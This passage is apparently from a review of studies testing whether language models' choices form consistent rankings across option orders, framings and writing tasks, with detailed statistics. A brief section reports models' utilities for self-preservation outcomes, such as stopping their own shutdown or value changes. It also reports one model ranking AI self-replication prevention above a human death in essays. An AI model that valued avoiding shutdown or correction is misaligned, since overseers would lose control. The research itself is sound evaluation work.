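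*A Cue's Hidden Price* found that putting a product's rating on a different scale or replacing a percentage with the equivalent fraction had little or no detectable effect on GPT-4o's choices. Describing the same fact as a gain or a loss strongly affected them.

Kireyev's method cannot show whether the models' choices were transitive, because he assumed that each hotel has a single value based on its features, which guarantees a ranking. The assumption has some indirect support. For five models, values estimated from choices between pairs of hotels correctly predicted 42% to 52% of choices from lists of five hotels, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

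## Moral rankings when the order of the options is swapped

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's uncorrected answers form a transitive ranking in each order of the options. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, presented every pair in both orders, and checked each order separately. Some of the models gave a transitive ranking in one order and almost the opposite ranking in the other. The investment experiments could not show this because they corrected for position before testing transitivity, and the hotel experiments could not because they assumed that a ranking existed.

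### Seven principles, six severity levels and two orders

The violations come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgment. Wasson and colleagues used seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. A one-sentence story illustrates a violation of each one. For example, a teenager who ignores her parents' curfew violates authority.

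Wasson and colleagues used six sets of seven stories about violations, with the sets ordered from most to least severe by ratings people gave in an earlier study. Each set contains 21 possible pairs of stories. Each model judged every pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of 21 answers per model and 60 sets across the five models.

Wasson and colleagues labelled the stories "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" and told the model to reply with only the number of the worse one. Before a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a probability. The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the model's answer and rescaled them to sum to 1. If a model gave "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.24, its choice probability for the first story would be 0.72/(0.72 + 0.24), or 0.75. Rescaling made little difference because the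 two numbers together received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model.

Reading choice probabilities directly from the model avoids sampling error. In experiments on people, these probabilities are estimated from repeated trials, so two rankings may differ by chance. With the model, any difference between the two orders comes from the change in the prompt. A reversal may still reflect a tiny difference, since a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to reverse a pair.

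### Three tests of transitivity

Wasson and colleagues tested each set of answers in three ways:

- Majority ranking: some ranking of the seven violations agrees with the model's more probable answer on every pair. This is weak stochastic transitivity applied to all seven.
- 90% ranking: some ranking agrees with the model on every pair, and the model gives each of those answers a probability of at least 0.9.
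- Mixture of rankings: some weighted combination of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

The triangle inequality is not enough to decide the mixture test for more than five options, so Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 rankings of the seven violations and had a computer search for weights on them that would produce the model's probabilities.

| Model | Majority ranking (of 12) | 90% ranking (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Severity levels with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
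|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 is far higher than random answers would achieve. Twenty-one coin tosses have 2,097,152 possible outcomes, and only 5,040 of them, about one in 416, form a ranking.

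The low score on the mixture test is harder to interpret because the test makes no allowance for error. Answers that follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair can still fail it, as with Bob's adviser. Llama 4, for example, passed the 90% test but failed the mixture test at the third severity level.

The design follows *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, in which Regenwetter and another group of colleagues (2025) tested 28 people. Everyone's answers were consistent with both a majority ranking and a mixture of rankings, while a version that allowed little error did poorly. The pass rates for people and language models are not comparable, because the statistical test used for people rejects a theory only if their answers depart from it by more than chance would explain, while the language models' answers had to fit almost exactly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in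 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared theories by how well they predicted models' choices and found that mixtures often did better than a single ranking.

### Small changes and near-reversals

Swapping the order of the stories changed either the ranking or the list of transitivity violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Of the other four, three were from GPT-5.2 and one was from DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking in both orders at two severity levels. At a third, it had a cycle involving authority, emotional care and loyalty in both orders, which Wasson and colleagues also count as consistent. DeepSeek's one consistent result was also a repeated cycle, so it did not give the same full ranking in both orders at any level.

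The figure of 26 includes both small changes and almost complete reversals. Both orders produced a transitive ranking in 14 of the 30 comparisons. For each of these 14, the table gives the rank correlation and the number of pairs that changed places, counted from the rankings that Wasson and colleagues published.

| Model | Severity levels with a ranking in both orders | Pairs reversed at each level (of 21) | Rank correlation |
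|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.81 to 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Gemini | 4, 5 | 17, 20 | −0.62, −0.90 |
| Grok | 1, 4 | 20, 18 | −0.90, −0.71 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 20 | −0.90 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept most of their ranking at every one of these levels, and the other three models reversed most of theirs, with no results in between. All 28 of these rankings pass the majority test, so it does not distinguish the two groups.

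Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, changed some answers by a wide margin. At the most severe level, it judged a drunk man propositioning everyone in a bar worse than a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. The probability it gave that answer fell from at least 0.9 in the original order to no more than 0.5 after the swap.

Testing only one order would have hidden the effect of order on the rankings. In the original order, Gemini and GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking at the fifth level, with physical care first and loyalty last. When the stories were swapped, GPT-5.2 reversed two pairs, while Gemini put loyalty first and physical care last.

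### Grok's fourth severity level

People rated the severity of each violation on a five-point scale. Wasson and colleagues single out Grok's answers at the fourth level as an almost complete reversal.

| Principle | Violation | Human rating | Grok's rank, original order | Grok's rank, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical care | A driver swerves to run over a squirrel | 3.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Sanctity | A morgue employee eats pizza off a corpse | 3.2 | 2 | 7 |
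| Liberty | A man insists that his girlfriend convert to his religion | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fairness | A card player cheats strangers | 2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Authority | A teenager ignores her parents' curfew | 2.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Emotional care | A man cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman | 3.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Loyalty | A coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team | 1.9 | 7 | 3 |

Grok's answers contain no cycles in either order of the options. In the original order, it judged running over the squirrel to be the worst of the seven and the bake sale the least bad. In the swapped order, it judged the bake sale to be worse than running over the squirrel or eating off the corpse.

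Three of the 21 pairs kept the same winner: the squirrel over the corpse, the curfew over the bake sale, and the blind date over the bake sale. The other 18 reversed, so the rank correlation is (3 − 18)/21, or −0.71. Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how far each item moves in the ranking, is −0.86.

Grok's first severity level is an even clearer case. Only one pair kept its winner, and in the swapped order Grok gave each answer a probability of at least 0.9. The probabilities for each of the 20 reversed pairs therefore moved by at least 40 percentage points, so the reversals can't be small shifts by a nearly undecided model.

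### A chooser who always picks the first option

A chooser who always picks the first option can produce a perfect reversal without having any preferences. If the experimenter presents each pair in the order of a fixed list (a, b, c), she picks a over b, b over c, and a over c, which gives the transitive ranking a, b, c. When the order within each pair is swapped, she picks b over a, c over b, and c over a, which gives the ranking c, b, a.

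| Original order | Her choice | Swapped order | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b? | a | b or a? | b |
| a or c? | a | c or a? | c |
| b or c? | b | c or b? | c |

Her answers rank a over b over c in the original order and c over b over a in the swapped order, so the rank correlation between the two is −1. She passes all three tests in both orders. She passes even the mixture test, because a single ranking followed without error is a mixture with all its weight on that ranking. The same is true for longer lists. Her rankings reproduce the order of the experimenter's list, so they contain no information about what she values.

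Wasson and colleagues argue that a model cannot be weighing moral values if its choices fit no ranking, but they accept that fitting a ranking does not prove that it is. Passing these tests may mean little, since the chooser who always picks the first-listed option does better on them than any of the five models.

Her habit would be much easier to detect if the experimenter tossed a coin to decide which option of each pair came first. Her answers would then be random, and with seven options they would form a ranking only once in 416 experiments. Averaging her answers over the two orders would also expose her, because she would choose every option exactly half the time. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that the average cannot distinguish a strong position effect from genuine indifference. In that paper's comparisons of product descriptions, film summaries and other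 texts, position decided between 8% and 84% of a model's choices, depending on the run.

Real models sometimes behave almost like this chooser. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. One version of OLMo, an open model, picked "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas.

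The original experiment did not balance which people appeared in which case. In about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set old against young, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the old. A model that always picked "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the old, and always picking "Case 2" instead would reverse that apparent preference. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. After they balanced the placement, the two OLMo models showed almost no preference on many questions.

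### Could position explain Grok's reversal?

A model's preference between two stories reverses only if it favours the same position in both orders, so position outweighed content in 18 of Grok's 21 comparisons at the fourth level. But Grok did not always choose the first story, or always the second, since either habit would have reversed all 21 pairs.

Her ranking would also be the same at every severity level if the experimenters used one fixed list of principles, but Grok's ranking changed. In the original order, it ranked liberty above physical care at the first level and below it at the fourth, and both comparisons reversed after the swap. If the list was fixed, Grok must have favoured one position for this pair at the first level and the other at the fourth.

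Wasson and colleagues do not say which principle came first in the original order, or whether they used the same list at every level. A separate list for each level could explain the change between levels, but not the pairs that kept the same winner. If they had shuffled the order of each pair independently, choosing purely by position would almost certainly have produced cycles.

A more realistic possibility is that Grok has a stable value for each violation and adds a fixed bonus, p, to whichever story comes first. A pair keeps its winner in both orders only when the difference in value is greater than p. This could explain why some pairs survived the swap, but it conflicts with which ones did. Write each violation's name for its value:

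- The squirrel beat the corpse in both orders, so squirrel − corpse > p.
- The blind date beat the bake sale in both orders, so blind date − bake sale > p.

Adding the two lines and regrouping gives

(squirrel − bake sale) + (blind date − corpse) > 2p.

At least one of the differences in brackets must therefore be greater than p, so that pair should have kept its winner when the order was swapped, but both pairs reversed. The same argument works if the bonus goes to the second story. Grok's answers can therefore be explained only by a position effect that is stronger for some pairs than for others, or by values that depend on the comparison.

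*Maya a1* (2026), a paper about a model built to choose among options, separates these influences by using identical options, as the reflexivity test did for portfolios. Training that model on shuffled options removed most of the reversals that depended on content, but the model still preferred certain positions when the descriptions gave it no reason to choose one option over another. Wasson and colleagues could run a similar check by using the same story as both situations. This would take only 42 more questions per model, one for each story.

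Even that check would not distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the number 1. Oh and Demberg tested this by printing "Case 2" above "Case 1" while leaving the scenarios where they were. This changed the scenario that Mistral 7B chose only 10% of the time, whereas swapping the scenarios and keeping the labels in their usual order changed it 78% of the time, so its choices depended mostly on position. Llama 3.1 70B's choices changed more often with the reversed labels (37%) than with the swapped scenarios (19%). Some of these changes are ordinary variation, since adding a separator between the parts of the prompt changed about 11% of each model's answers.

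### The averaged rankings

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, a common practice in research on moral judgment. Four of the five models then passed both the majority test and the mixture test. Llama 4 failed both, with cycles in 11 sets of three principles.

| Model | Ranking after averaging, from worst violation to least bad |
|---|---|
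| GPT-5.2 | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Gemini | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Grok | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |

These rankings suggest that four models from different companies share a moral outlook, and they resemble the human results, in which most people ranked physical care first and loyalty last. But Gemini's ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's even though Gemini failed the mixture test in all 12 of its separate sets. The averages don't show that one of these two models mostly kept its judgments when the stories swapped places, while the other reversed nearly all of them at two levels.

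Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact and write that those of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the rankings these models gave in separate sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average is identical to the ranking it gave at the fourth severity level in both orders. Averaging over the two orders also cancels at least part of a position effect, as in the investment experiments, so the average may reflect a weak preference that position had hidden in the separate answers.

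That preference may not reflect moral principles, because the stories at each level are only roughly equal in severity. Their ratings differ by up to about one point on the five-point scale, and people rated the physical-care story as worse than the loyalty story at every level. A model that ranked the stories only by how bad each act was could also put physical care first and loyalty last.

### What the severity levels can and cannot test

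Swapping the order of two stories changes only how the choice is described, so a model that changes its answer violates description invariance. Changing the severity level replaces the stories themselves. The loyalty story is about an ambassador mocking Americans at the first level and the bake sale at the fourth. A model may reasonably rank loyalty differently in the two cases, and Wasson and colleagues leave it to moral philosophers and other specialists to say whether it should.

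The transitivity tests compare the seven stories within a level, so they would be equally valid if a story illustrated the wrong principle. This is possible, because the researchers did not check whether the models classified the stories as people do.

### Answers before any reasoning

Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in every model and took all the probabilities from the first token. They note that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions, and they say the method cannot be used after a model has deliberated. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide token probabilities.

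*Think Before You Lie* (2026) shows a way around this when researchers have access to a model's internal outputs. In its experiments, the model is given a choice between an honest act and a deceptive one, and the researchers immediately read the probabilities of "A" and "B". In a separate condition, the model writes up to 64 sentences of deliberation and is then asked for its decision before the researchers read the probabilities. Researchers could compare the moral violations in the same way.

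Reasoning might improve transitivity without making the rankings under the two orders agree. Andrews cites an experiment in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied much better with the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity. The evidence on whether reasoning reduces position effects is mixed. Written reasoning increased the position effect in the small models that Buchanan and Foster tested on portfolios. In Huang's moral dilemmas, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last answer, which went from −0.13 to −0.02, but the model still favoured a particular answer word.

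Models don't always use reasoning when it is turned on. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens for 99% of Huang's questions.

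## Country rankings and utilities when the writing task changes

Users may ask a language model for a news article one day and a Reddit post the next, and the model may face the same choice while writing both. This is a larger change than swapping two options. In 2025, researchers reported that the choices of large models fit a single set of utilities, which barely changes when the question is paraphrased or translated. In a 2026 experiment that put similar choices inside different writing tasks, the broad rankings held, but many of their details changed.

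### One utility for each outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The models answered with a single letter. The researchers usually presented each pair ten times in each order and combined the answers from both orders.

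They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a noise term σ(x). Each time the chooser faces a question, the value of each outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and she picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that she chooses x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

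where Φ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both noise terms are 1, she chooses x 76% of the time. If both noise terms are 0.5, she chooses x 92% of the time.

Like the values that Kireyev fitted to hotel choices, these utilities cannot contain a cycle. They always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but can violate the strong version if some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The chooser then picks a over b 92% of the time but a over c only 74% of the time. Because the noise attaches to each outcome, a Thurstonian chooser can be described both as having a single noisy ranking and as having a mixture of rankings.

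Since the utility model can't represent a cycle, evidence of transitivity has to come from how well it fits and from the choices themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities predicted unseen choices more accurately for larger language models. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate fell as the language models grew, to below 1% for the largest, compared with the 25% expected if choices were random.

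Two features of the experiment help keep that rate low. A random set of three outcomes is often easy to rank, as with the kayak, the fall in poverty and the asteroid. The researchers also averaged over the two orders before looking for cycles, which removes much of any position effect. They argue that position effects reflect indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Averaging turns the first pair of answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities fitted much better after this correction.

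Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on presentation by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different option labels and phrasings. They also placed the questions after long extracts from software engineering work. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly. However, none of these versions required the model to use its choice in a piece of writing.

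### The same choice in five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked each question neutrally and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For the writing tasks, they told the model what it was writing before listing the options, then told it to write the piece and state its choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

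| | Country experiment | Utility experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 15 countries | 50 outcomes |
| Question | Which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture, is more democratic, or has a higher life expectancy? | Which outcome is preferable? |
| Pairs | 105 for each of the six traits | 1,225 |
| Repetitions in each task | 20 in each order | 10 in each order |
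| Choices per model | 126,000 | 122,500 |

A vlogger and a journalist may have different reasons for naming a country, so changing the task may do more than describe the same choice in different words. The experiment shows whether the choices changed, whatever the reason.

### Changes in the country rankings

For each model, Trhlik and colleagues compared all ten pairs of the five tasks on every trait, which made 60 comparisons. They excluded answers that changed when the two countries swapped places, which removed about a fifth of the trials. With Llama-3.3-70B, they also tested the effects of paraphrasing the instructions and changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

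| What changed | Significant comparisons | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |

The last column is based on the significance threshold, which 5% of comparisons pass by chance when nothing has changed. Temperature had no more effect than chance would produce. The result for paraphrasing is also compatible with chance, since 30 independent comparisons would produce three or more false alarms about 19% of the time. The writing task clearly made a difference, including with the paraphrased instructions, where 31 of 60 comparisons were significant.

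Few of Llama's rankings came close to reversing. On the four subjective traits, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.92, compared with 0.98 between the two wordings of the same task. Countries moved one place on average between tasks, and six at most.

Some of the movement was between the Global North and the Global South. In the neutral version, Llama ranked Global North countries an average of 2.7 places higher than Global South countries on the subjective traits. In vlog scripts the gap was only 0.7 places. On the two objective traits the gap was 7.5 places in every task, so all seven northern countries ranked above all eight southern ones. The other four models' rankings also shifted towards the South in vlog scripts and towards the North in the neutral version. In an earlier audit, Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions without a writing task and concluded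 that it favours the North. Their neutral questions probably made the bias look larger than it would in some other tasks.

The significance test can miss large changes. It labels one country in each pair as first and adds up the changes in how often that country wins, counting gains as positive and losses as negative. If the first country wins about half of the 105 pairs in one task and the whole ranking reverses in another, the gains and losses nearly cancel. The test could therefore miss the kind of reversal that Grok showed on moral questions.

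A second test avoids this problem by comparing each country's rank in one task with its rank in another. For Llama-3.3-70B, 36% of these comparisons were significant when the task changed and 9% when only the wording changed.

### Transitivity within each task

Trhlik and colleagues ranked countries by wins minus losses, which produces a ranking even when the choices contain a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat d, the method ties a, b and c above d. For the 50 outcomes, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes a ranking. Neither method can reveal a cycle, and the main results include no count of cycles.

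Their detailed tables do rule out cycles in one case. For each model and trait, they show how often each country beat each other country across all five tasks. On life expectancy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the same winner in 104 of the 105 pairs, leaving aside answers that changed with the order of the options. Those 104 results fit a single ranking, from Japan and Switzerland at the top to Kenya and Nigeria at the bottom. The remaining two countries, Saudi Arabia and the United States, are next to each other in that ranking, so Claude's choices in a given task contained no cycle whichever of them it favoured.

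Six of the ten comparisons between tasks were nevertheless significant for this trait. A pair of countries with the same winner in every task doesn't affect the test, so all six results must come from Saudi Arabia and the United States. That would happen if Claude favoured one country in three tasks and the other in the remaining two, because six of the ten comparisons would then be between tasks with different winners. Claude's preferences therefore seem to have been transitive within each task but different between tasks, although the only difference was that two adjacent countries in the ranking swapped places.

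A comparison can count as significant even when few winners change. On democracy, eight of Claude's ten comparisons were significant, but the winner varied in only 11 of the 105 pairs.

The same check does not work for most of the other traits, where many more pairs varied. Trhlik and colleagues have published all the individual choices, so other researchers could count the cycles within each task directly.

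### A stable ranking with many local changes

The utility experiment produced three headline figures that seem to conflict:

- The rankings of the 50 outcomes in different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96.
- Counting each outcome separately for each model, 60.8% had a significantly different rank in at least two tasks.
- For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

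The correlation is high because the outcomes differ so much. Nuclear war stays near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease stays far above it, whatever the model is writing. These large differences leave room for many small movements. The formula for Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of outcomes and d is the number of places each one moves. With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, Σd² is 833, or about 17 per outcome. An outcome can therefore move by about four places in a typical case without lowering the correlation any further. The average movement was in fact about 2.5 places.

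The 60.8% figure represents 152 of 250 cases (50 outcomes in each of five models). Each case had ten chances to count, because a significant difference in rank between any two of the five tasks was enough. Only 21.9% of all 2,500 comparisons were significant, or about 36% of comparisons among the outcomes that changed rank somewhere. If an outcome had one rank in four tasks and a different rank in the fifth, 40% of its comparisons would differ. The results therefore resemble a ranking in which many outcomes are out of place in one task more than a ranking that changes with every task.

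An exchange rate here is the utility of one outcome divided by the utility of another, with "no change" set to zero. It can shift a great deal while the ranking stays the same, and hardly at all when two outcomes change places. Here is an invented example:

| Outcome | Utility in task 1 | Utility in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cure for a disease | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A life saved in region X | 6.1 | 4.0 |
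| A life saved in region Y | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Receiving $100 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Only the two regions swap places in the ranking, and the exchange rate between them moves only from 1.02 to 0.98. A life saved in region X ranks above $100 in both tasks, but it is worth 6.1 times as much as the money in the first and 2.7 times as much in the second, a 2.3-fold change.

A correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes can be strong despite many local reversals. This explains how Mazeika and colleagues could find strong correlations between different versions of their questions. They might still have reported a strong correlation if they had put every question inside a Reddit post.

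### How firm is the exchange-rate figure?

The 2.47-fold change is harder to interpret than the changes in rank because it compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and random error alone would make that ratio greater than 1. If each estimate had a random error of about 20%, the highest would typically be 1.6 times the lowest even if the writing task had no effect. The average change between two tasks is smaller, at 1.55-fold for the median pair. Trhlik and colleagues tested paraphrases only in the country experiment, so they did not measure how far exchange rates move when only the wording changes.

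The ratios also depend on the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 6 and 3 relative to "no change", so the exchange rate is 2. If the model then ranks "no change" three units lower, the utilities become 9 and 6 and the rate falls to 1.5, although the gap between the two outcomes is the same. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which ranked the status quo very low in Reddit posts. When the denominator is close to zero, a tiny change in it can also make the ratio enormous. For one in 20 pairs of outcomes, Mistral's exchange rate changed at least 155-fold.

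These ratios compare utilities, while the earlier work's famous exchange rates compare numbers of lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives, then found the numbers with equal utility. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The 2.47-fold change is in the ratio of two utilities, so it does not mean that the figure of ten would become four or 25 in another task.

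Part of the writing task's effect came through the reasoning the model wrote before choosing. When Qwen3-30B answered immediately, as the models in the earlier study did, the median change in its exchange rates fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold, and the share of outcomes that changed rank significantly fell from 70% to 56%.

### Which outcomes changed places

The rankings changed most for animals and human lives and least for world events. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that a model's preferences depend more on context when a question has no objective answer. Another possible reason is that the outcomes in some categories are much closer in utility. The list includes 14 ways of extending or saving a human life, which differ only in the region and in whether the benefit is a death prevented or a year of healthy life, so a slight change in utility can reorder them. The six world events include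 a nuclear war and a nuclear disarmament treaty, which are too far apart in utility for a small change to reorder.

The evidence about self-preservation is also mixed. The four outcomes in this category include stopping an attempt to shut the model down and stopping an attempt to change its values. They often moved relative to other kinds of outcome, but three of the five models ranked the four in the same order in every task. The lowest correlation in the category was 0.40, for Mistral, which is what results when one of the four outcomes moves up two places and pushes two others down.

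Some reversals matter regardless of their size. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing vlog scripts and for none in the other three versions. An evaluator who asked only the neutral question would conclude that Claude always ranks preventing the human death higher.

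The neutral question does not produce a ranking midway between those of the writing tasks. Outcomes moved an average of 3.0 places between Reddit posts and the other versions, and 2.7 places between the neutral version and the others. For news articles, school essays and vlog scripts, the average was 2.3.

### Noise and capability

Trhlik and colleagues observe that sensitivity to context seems to increase with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant changes in both experiments and Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest. The table also includes other measures, such as how often each model chose the same country in both orders.

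| Model | Country comparisons, significant (of 60) | Same country chosen in both orders | Outcome ranks, significant changes | Outcome ranks, average places moved | Exchange rate, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 76% | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 74% | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 82% | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
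| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 86% | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

Claude's outcomes moved no further than those of the smallest model, but its changes were significant almost three times as often, probably because its choices were less noisy. Suppose a change of task moves the difference in utility between two outcomes from +0.5 to −0.5. If the combined noise, √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²), is 2, the model will choose the first outcome about 12 times out of 20 in one task and 8 times out of 20 in the other, which could easily be chance. If the noise is 0.5, the same change in utility will produce counts of about 17 and 3, which are clear evidence of a change.

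Experiments on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, support this explanation. Lowering its temperature increased the number of significant country comparisons from 22 to between 25 and 31. Having it answer without reasoning made its choices more consistent between orders and raised the number to 41, even though the effect itself shrank. The difference between its neutral and vlog answers in how far it favoured northern countries fell by half, from 2.0 places to 1.0.

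Noise does not fully explain the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B gave more consistent answers than Qwen but had fewer significant changes. Claude also had the largest change in exchange rates, which measures the size of a change rather than its significance. However, these estimates may be less precise for a decisive model, because if it always chooses one outcome over another, its choices show that the gap in utility is large but not how large.

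Five models are too few to establish a trend. If sensitivity were unrelated to capability, the strongest of five models would still be the most sensitive, and the weakest the least, one time in 20. The second experiment found the same pattern, but it used the same five models, so it is weak evidence about other models. The models also differ in developer, training data and architecture. Only the two Llama models are from the same family, and their results are mixed. The larger one had more significant changes, but its outcomes moved only about half as far.

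Such a trend would be compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer cycles. As noise falls, a model's choices within one task fit a ranking more closely, and differences between its rankings in two tasks become easier to see. Less noise could therefore make a model look more coherent in a test of transitivity but less coherent in a test of invariance, even if its underlying utilities stayed the same.

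### Smaller steps in value

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether models' preferences are as transitive as they seem even within one framing. They took 100 statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a stronger version to the original, and the original to some other statement, it should prefer the stronger version to that other statement.

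When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared the versions with another statement, the better versions did at least as well as the worse ones at every step in only 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations.

This result is less damaging than it looks beside a cycle rate below 1%. Each case involves six steps from one version to the next, and it fails if the win rate dips at any step. If the steps were independent, a failure rate of 8% per step would produce the same average. Many dips are also not cycles. If one version beats the other statement 80% of the time and a better version beats that statement 75% of the time, this violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity.

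The test is also too lenient in that a flat line passes. A model that never chose any of the seven versions would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had the highest score, 80%, but its choices changed little from one version to the next and showed a significant trend less often than those of any other configuration.

The medium version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than both the small and large versions, with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions scored 25%, 54% and 41%. With reasoning, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered that of another model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%.

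### Who asks, and in which words

Preferences may depend on who is asking as well as on the task. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model in April 2026, as evidence that preferences shift substantially with who asks and how. The tests covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about model welfare.

Paraphrasing can have a larger effect than it did on the country rankings. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between numbers, baby names and fictional cities, using 50 paraphrases of a question such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?" The models chose the higher of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, for example, and most favoured names that start with a vowel. Small changes in the question strengthened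 or weakened such tendencies, usually for no obvious reason. One possible exception is "Which item would you select first?", which may encourage a model to choose the item that comes first alphabetically.

A model has less reason to choose between two baby names than between two countries' life expectancies, so a slight effect from the wording can determine its choice. This happened in Huang's moral dilemmas when a model had almost no preference between the options.

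Blumer and colleagues could not have found a preference cycle among three items, because the models never compared all three pairs in any set of three. They arranged about 200 items in a ring and compared each item only with its two neighbours, so the only possible cycle would have run through every item.

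## Pooling answers from several framings

Researchers often pool a chooser's answers by averaging them over several wordings, orders or tasks before testing them. Pooling reduces random error, and averaging over both orders of a pair can cancel a position effect. But the average can have properties that none of the original sets of answers had.

### Three misleading averages

Suppose a chooser ranks a over b over c in framing F and c over b over a in framing G, and never makes a mistake. She always picks a over b in F and never in G, so on average she picks a 50% of the time. The other two pairs also average 50%. An indifferent chooser who tossed a coin each time would produce the same averages, as would a chooser with a cycle in F and the opposite cycle in G.

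The result also depends on which framings the experimenter includes. If three wordings produce the first ranking and one produces the second, the pooled answers match the first ranking 75% of the time for every pair, and the chooser seems to moderately prefer a to b and b to c.

Pooling can also create a cycle. Here a chooser has a different ranking in each of three framings, and the table shows how often she picks the first option named:

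| Comparison | Framing 1 (a, b, c) | Framing 2 (b, c, a) | Framing 3 (c, a, b) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| c over a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

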